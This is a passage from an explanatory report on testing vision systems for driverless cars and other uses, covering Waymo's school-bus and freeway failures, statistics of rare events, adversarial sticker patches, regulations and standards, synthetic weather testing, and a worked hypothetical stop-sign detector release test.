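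A test of the bus detector alone would have shown nothing wrong. A closed-loop test with a perfect object list might have caught the fault if it covered the whole stop, not just the braking. Any reasonable list of test conditions would have included this one, since the law defines it and Waymo had programmed its cars to stop.

The failure was also rare enough for a fairly large test to miss. Waymo knows of 13 events connected with this behaviour in about eight weeks, one found by its own monitoring and 12 that led to citations. The company told CBS News that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters per week (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). If "thousands" means 2,000, about one encounter in 1,200 went wrong. At that rate, a simulation of 1,000 random encounters would have had more than a 40% chance of showing no failure. The true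 rate was probably higher, because some violations must have gone unrecorded and many encounters involve a bus that isn't loading.

All these conditions were ordinary, and a tester could have named any of them without a world model. But the sample is biased towards such cases, because people can describe almost any failure clearly once it has happened.

### Malicious patches outside research

The real-world attacks NIST describes used wigs and cropped or blurred images, not optimised patches. Patches don't appear in Waymo's recall reports on poles, chains, school buses and floods either, but recalls deal with product defects, so those reports would be unlikely to cover attacks.

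Even a total lack of public reports would be weak evidence that attacks are rare. If each attack has a probability d of being publicly reported, then by the rule of three, zero reports would be compatible with up to about 3/d attacks, or about 300 if d is 1%.

The detection rate, d, is probably low. Most drivers will never know that their dashboard failed to show a speed limit, and their cars may not keep the images. If a patch hides an intruder from a security camera, the system logs nothing. To confirm that a sticker caused a failure, an investigator would have to find it before it wears off or somebody removes it, then compare its effect with that of a control patch. Even a large car driving past a school bus in daylight can escape notice. When NHTSA opened *Investigation PE25013* into one such incident, the agency thought it highly likely that similar ones had already happened.

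The lack of reported attacks is stronger evidence against frequent, conspicuous attacks than against rare or subtle ones. If stickers regularly made driverless taxis run stop signs, the companies would have video of it, and police and passengers would notice. It is also plausible that few people try, because hiding attacks rarely worked on the production cars in the rooftop tests, and putting a bag over a stop sign is a simpler way to make drivers miss it.

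These results don't put an upper limit on how often attacks may occur next year. The rule of three assumes a constant rate, but one effective patch design posted online could be on a thousand signs within a week.

### How a test result ages

A test result applies only to the software version, sensors and surroundings that were tested, and all of these change. In the August 2025 release, a behaviour that had been harmless for years became dangerous because engineers changed a different part of the system. Anyone who had retested only the accuracy of the new prediction method could have missed the effect on school buses.

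Frequent updates also limit what a company can learn from its mileage. Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week, according to NHTSA. If an event had never occurred in those 100 million miles, the rule of three would put its rate below three per 100 million miles. But the cars ran many different software releases over that distance. The August release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo began replacing it on 5 November, so it drove perhaps 14 million miles. An event that never happened in those miles could still occur as often as once every 4.7 million miles, or about every two weeks across the fleet. Miles driven on earlier releases help to estimate the new release's rate only to the extent that the releases behave alike.

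They also included a summer. American schools are mostly closed in July, so the miles driven then contain few school buses.

Test results from one sensor may not hold for its replacement, just as they may not when a hospital changes scanners. Waymo's recall over floods covered its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. If these generations use different cameras or lidar, patch results and rendered images made for the older sensors need rechecking on the newer ones.

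A car's surroundings can change because the world changes or because the company expands its service. After Waymo added freeways to its service, its cars repeatedly had trouble with freeway construction zones. In April 2026, six of them drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On one day in May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both. Results from city streets could not have predicted how often these errors would happen on freeways.

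### What monitoring adds

Monitoring after release samples real use, so it covers conditions that nobody listed, and each condition appears as often as it really occurs. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known school bus event on 22 September 2025, three days before the first citation. Engineers noticed that these events were becoming more frequent, traced the cause in October and began to install a fix on 5 November, 44 days after the first event. The update reached the last car on 17 November. That is quick for a car recall, but all 12 citations date from those weeks.

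Monitoring is also the only way to find out whether a fix works in use. Waymo reported that it had successfully validated the school bus update before installing it. A year later, in November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because most of the violations under review had happened after the whole fleet received it (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

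No test of the software alone would have revealed the cause of one of the later violations. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus. These details come from a preliminary account by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, titled *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

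Something similar happened with construction zones. All of Waymo's driverless cars had the new software by 29 June. On 5 November, three entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to get past police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, as CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo's later filings list eight events involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*). None of these events caused a collision or an injury. The fix may still have reduced the rate of such events, but nobody can tell without knowing how many construction zones the cars passed correctly.

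Good logs allow a rough estimate of how much is still missing from the list of conditions. A result known as the Good–Turing estimate puts the probability that the next event will be of a new type at about

number of types seen exactly once / number of events recorded

If engineers sort 10,000 unusual events into types and find 40 types with only one event each, then about 0.4% of future unusual events should be of a type they haven't seen. The figure depends on how finely they divide the types. It also leaves out events that the monitoring doesn't flag, and when a detector misses an object, the monitoring often flags nothing. Waymo's cars could at least record that they had touched a chain. Somebody has to discover a missed speed limit sign or tumour by other means, perhaps years later.

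A developer can also reduce u by narrowing the system's operating conditions. On the day the flood swept away its car, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop driving at times and places where faster roads were more likely to flood. It could do this without a new model or proof that the cars could handle water. But the restriction covers only a danger Waymo had already identified, and it depends on an accurate forecast and map.

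## How test results enter a decision to deploy

Waymo used weather controls to keep its cars away from certain roads without changing the software. Before release, a developer can similarly decide whether to ship a system, restrict its use, repair it or hold it back. Laws and standards describe the evidence for that decision, but they mostly leave the developer to decide what performance is acceptable.

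### What laws and standards ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (European Commission, *Article 15*). Paragraph 4 covers errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, so a synthetic test of rain or a new camera would be relevant there. Paragraph 5 covers attackers and requires measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". A patch test is an obvious way to check those measures, but the article doesn't require one. Developers must also declare the system's accuracy in its instructions, though a single aggregate figure could satisfy that requirement.

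Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires developers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they define beforehand, but lets them choose the thresholds.

These duties don't apply yet. After amendments in 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as biometrics and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Developers who follow official harmonised standards will be presumed to comply. By October 2026 only one such standard had appeared, on quality management, so there is not yet an official way to measure robustness to patches or fog. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) found shortcomings in the legal provisions themselves. They wrote the paper partly to inform the missing standards.

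Article 15 doesn't bind carmakers directly, because the Act lists road vehicles in section B of Annex I. For those vehicles, the Commission only has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes vehicle rules. The August 2028 date applies to products in section A, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

The main new vehicle rules come from the UN's vehicle forum, which in June 2026 adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. They require evidence from simulation, track tests and real-world trials (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026)). Virtual test tools have to meet credibility criteria, but requiring simulation doesn't guarantee a test of the vision model, because a simulator can bypass it by giving the planner a perfect object list.

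Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global rules for automated driving, notes that manufacturers must describe the operational design domain, including weather and lighting. The performance requirements are qualitative, for example that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The drafters relied mainly on audited safety management, monitoring after release and a safety case, rather than strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). A safety case is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The global rules don't automatically become US law.

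*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles. It names driving scenarios, such as another vehicle cutting in, and gives principles for judging whether a virtual toolchain is credible. The 2022 text also includes an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate through driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death.

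In the US, FDA's main document on AI in medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), was still a non-binding draft in July 2026. It lists model evasion, which includes adversarial patches, among the security threats to consider. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is final, lets a manufacturer describe in advance how it will retrain and retest a device, including the acceptance criteria, and then make those changes without a new application each time.

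Two ISO documents give carmakers more detailed methods. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, such as a camera that works as designed but can't distinguish a grey coat from a grey wall. Developers who follow it try to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. It doesn't cover cybersecurity threats, so a team could follow it closely and test for low sun without ever testing an adversarial patch. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this safety work to errors of AI components in road vehicles. NIST's taxonomy of attacks provides a vocabulary for threat models but doesn't require any testing.

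| Text | Adversarial patch tests | Synthetic stress tests | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | not named; measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate" | not named | developer sets it in advance |
| UN rules for automated driving | not named | simulation required, with track and road tests | no numbers |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | not named | allowed if the tools are credible | indicative: 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour |
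| FDA guidance | evasion named as a threat in the draft | not required | manufacturer proposes it |
| ISO 21448 | outside its scope | allowed | developer sets it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | not required | allowed | developer sets it |
| NIST taxonomy | describes the attacks | outside its scope | none |

### Haze, blur and wet lenses

Developers can test how a vision system handles natural conditions without building a renderer. The Natural Robustness Toolkit, or NRTK (2026), is open-source software that alters existing images to imitate weather and camera faults. The company Kitware develops it with funding from the US defence department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. According to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, the funding programme is meant to solve the problem of separate defence projects each building their own test tools, which are often incompatible.

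NRTK's *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision* matches real hazards to the functions that simulate them. These include haze, water droplets on the lens, vibration, poor focus, sensor noise, lens distortion and air turbulence. Haze shows how such a function works. The usual formula mixes each pixel value I with the colour of the haze A, depending on the distance d to whatever the pixel shows:

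I′ = I · e^(−kd) + A · (1 − e^(−kd))

The tester raises k to thicken the haze. With k = 0.01 per metre and haze of brightness 0.8, a dark coat's apparent brightness rises from 0.1 to 0.38 at 50 metres and to 0.54 at 100 metres. Because the effect depends on distance, the tester needs a depth map, which gives the distance for every pixel. Running the detector at many values of k shows where its performance starts to collapse, which a single accuracy figure can't show.

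The same page lists hazards the toolkit has no functions for yet, including shadows, glare, dirt on the lens and unfamiliar viewing angles, some of which matter a great deal for driving. The toolkit also covers only natural conditions, so a team that wants to test with adversarial patches needs other software, such as the open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which IBM started.

Kitware has applied the toolkit to ship-detection models and to overhead imagery. Kitware's *NAML 2026* (2026), a notice for a naval workshop, says the toolkit is meant for test engineers who must verify a supplier's claims without seeing the model or its training data.

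NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026) says that the altered images "complement, not replace" full validation, and advises against using them for certification, as the only form of validation, or to predict exact performance in use. In February 2026, NRTK's developers were still collecting real degraded images for comparison. They also warn that applying blur and then noise may not reproduce what happens when both occur at once. In *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, RichardWebster and Veenhuis (2026) call field data the gold standard. Results from altered images are best used to find the conditions in which a model looks weak, so that the data-collection budget can be spent there.

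### A release test for a stop-sign detector

The example below follows one release of a hypothetical detector from start to finish. All test sizes, pass marks and results are illustrative.

A company wants to use a stop-sign detector in driverless delivery vans. The operational design domain is city streets with limits up to 50 km/h, by day or night, in dry weather or rain but not snow. A van at 50 km/h that reacts in half a second and brakes gently, at 3 m/s², needs about 39 metres to stop. The team therefore scores each approach to a sign, rather than each frame, and counts it as a miss if the detector hasn't registered the sign by the time the van is 40 metres away.

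The team picks five scene factors:

- daylight, low sun or night
- dry or raining
- sign fully visible or partly behind branches
- new or faded sign
- plain or busy background

These make 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations, and the team renders 50 approaches for each, with different streets, signs and trees.

In the patch threat model, an attacker can put stickers on up to a tenth of the sign's face and can watch how the vans behave, but can't see inside the model. The team's own search is still white-box, because a patch the attacker made on another model might happen to work on this one. The team also tries patches made on public detectors. If the detector includes a patch defence, the search has to target the defence too. Each test has two controls, a clean sign and a sign with grey stickers of the same size as the patch.

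Before anyone runs the detector, the team writes down the pass marks.

| Test | Size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded real approaches, each to a different sign | 12,000 | at most 15 misses |
| Rendered approaches | 50 per combination | more than 2 misses in a combination triggers a test on real signs |
| Real signs on a closed road, for a condition that rendering flags | 60 different set-ups | no misses |
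| Ten strongest sticker designs, printed | 20 signs each | no design hides a sign that the detector finds with grey stickers |

The company wants 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 0.2% of signs on ordinary drives. A test of 3,000 approaches with at most one miss would provide that, but a detector with a true miss rate of 0.05%, a quarter of the limit, would fail it 44% of the time. With 12,000 approaches and up to 15 misses allowed, the same detector would almost certainly pass, while one with a true miss rate of 0.2% would have only about a 3% chance of passing.

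A bad result in the rendering test leads only to further work because, with 48 combinations, some can look bad by chance. Even if the true miss rate were 1% in every combination, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one had more than two misses. The record should also state the limits of the small physical tests. The true miss rate could still be as high as 5% after 60 set-ups without a miss, and as high as 14% after 20 signs without one.

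In the first run, the detector misses 6 of the 12,000 recorded signs and passes easily. In the renders, the miss rate exceeds the limit for four combinations of conditions, all involving night, rain and branches. Together they produce 58 misses in 200 approaches, compared with 2 in 200 for the matching scenes without branches. The team then sets up 60 real signs behind branches on a closed road at night, with sprinklers for rain, and the detector misses 9. The renders exaggerate the miss rate (29% against 15%) but reveal a real weakness. Only about 30 of the 12,000 recorded approaches had this combination, so the ordinary test could hardly have revealed it.

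One of the ten sticker designs also hides 7 of its 20 signs. The detector has now failed two of its tests.

To repair the detector, the team retrains it on 2,000 new renders of signs behind wet branches at night. It then does excellently on cases it has seen, but not on ones it hasn't. In a second attempt, the team adds 1,500 photographs of real signs behind branches, taken in other cities.

| Misses at night, in rain, behind branches | First version | Retrained on renders | Retrained on renders and photographs |
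|---|---|---|---|
| Original renders (200) | 58 | 3 | 5 |
| Renders with new signs and trees (200) | 55 | 34 | 8 |
| Real signs, newly set up each time (60) | 9 | 8 | 0 |

Anyone who looked only at the top row would have deployed the middle version, which did slightly better there but was nearly as bad as the original on real signs.

Even when each retest uses fresh signs, repeated attempts raise the chance that an inadequate detector passes. A detector with a true miss rate of 5% has about a 5% chance of passing the 60-sign test on a single attempt, but about a 38% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The team should therefore report every attempt and require a larger test after repeated failures.

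Retraining produces a new model, so the team repeats all the tests, including the ordinary drives, on new recordings. It also has to make new stickers, because the old ones were optimised against the previous model. The detector passes everything except the sticker test, where one new design hides 4 of 20 signs.

By its own rules, the company can't release the vans with this detector as their only way of finding stop signs. It could add a map of stop signs and test the combined system, including in places where the map is out of date. It could also release the detector as a dashboard display for human drivers, with different pass marks. It shouldn't decide after seeing the result that four signs out of 20 are acceptable. If it has good reasons to relax the mark, it should record them in the safety case next to the original mark.

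### Retraining on the failures

The middle column of the table is invented, but published experiments have found the same pattern. Zhang, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on generated images, and it improved far more on such images than on real photographs. Alcorn and colleagues' retrained network still failed on most poses of new objects.

The problem predates generated images. In *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Geirhos, Temme and colleagues trained networks on images with one kind of distortion. The networks beat humans on that distortion but did very badly on others. Training on images with scattered black and white pixels didn't even help with a different kind of random noise.

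*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) is the broadest comparison, covering 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Models that were more robust to synthetic changes were often little or no more robust to natural shifts, such as newly collected photographs. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which reduced the drop in accuracy on natural shifts in several cases but did not remove most of it.

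Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) disagreed in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, where they found that methods that helped with simulated blur also helped with real blurry photographs they had collected. The two findings are compatible because simulated blur closely resembles real blur, while no set of artificial corruptions resembles a new collection of photographs taken by other people in other places. A developer can expect a repair to carry over roughly to the extent that the model processes the synthetic and real conditions similarly, and can measure that extent only by testing on real images. All these models are old, so the size of the effect may differ now, but testing for it takes the same work.

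Hardening a detector against patches can also make it miss objects that have no patch. A team that reported only DINO's accuracy on patched signs in *REAP* would have called the adversarial training a success and overlooked the clean signs that the trained detector missed.

### Patches or weather?

Test budgets are limited, and security researchers and safety engineers tend to disagree about how to spend them. Security researchers want worst-case tests, because a failure that never occurs in ordinary driving can become common once somebody publishes a design that causes it.

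Safety engineers argue that the known harm comes from ordinary things, such as the poles and floods behind Waymo's recalls, while most attacks meant to hide objects from detection failed on production cars. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made a related argument from within machine learning in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They noted that an attacker can cover a stop sign or knock it over, and that signs also fall over on their own, so a car needs to cope with a missing sign either way.

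For the hypothetical vans, the disagreement depends on how often the fleet meets each condition. Suppose the fleet makes 10 million approaches to stop signs a year. If 0.25% of them involve night, rain and branches, and the first version misses 15% of those, it will miss 3,750 signs. A sticker that works 35% of the time would need about 10,700 approaches to cause as many misses. One stickered sign would be enough if the fleet passed it 30 times a day, which is 10,950 approaches a year.

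One sticker could cause as many misses as all the wet branches in the city if it stays up for a year, but only about 74 if somebody removes it after a week. The comparison depends on how many signs attackers alter and how quickly the company notices. Neither side has good data on how many signs are altered, but the company can influence how quickly it notices, for instance by flagging any mapped stop sign that several vans in a row fail to detect.

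A patch takes a few hours of computing, so a modest white-box search and ten printed designs cost little compared with recording 12,000 approaches. For a driving system, the evidence supports spending most of the test budget on natural conditions and keeping a small patch test in every release. Defences are harder to justify because they can reduce accuracy on clean images or slow the system down.

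Attack tests matter more for a face check or a security camera than for a delivery van. Few people gain anything when a van misses a stop sign, but the person in front of the camera may profit directly from an error, as the man with the wigs in New Jersey did, and can keep trying until something works.
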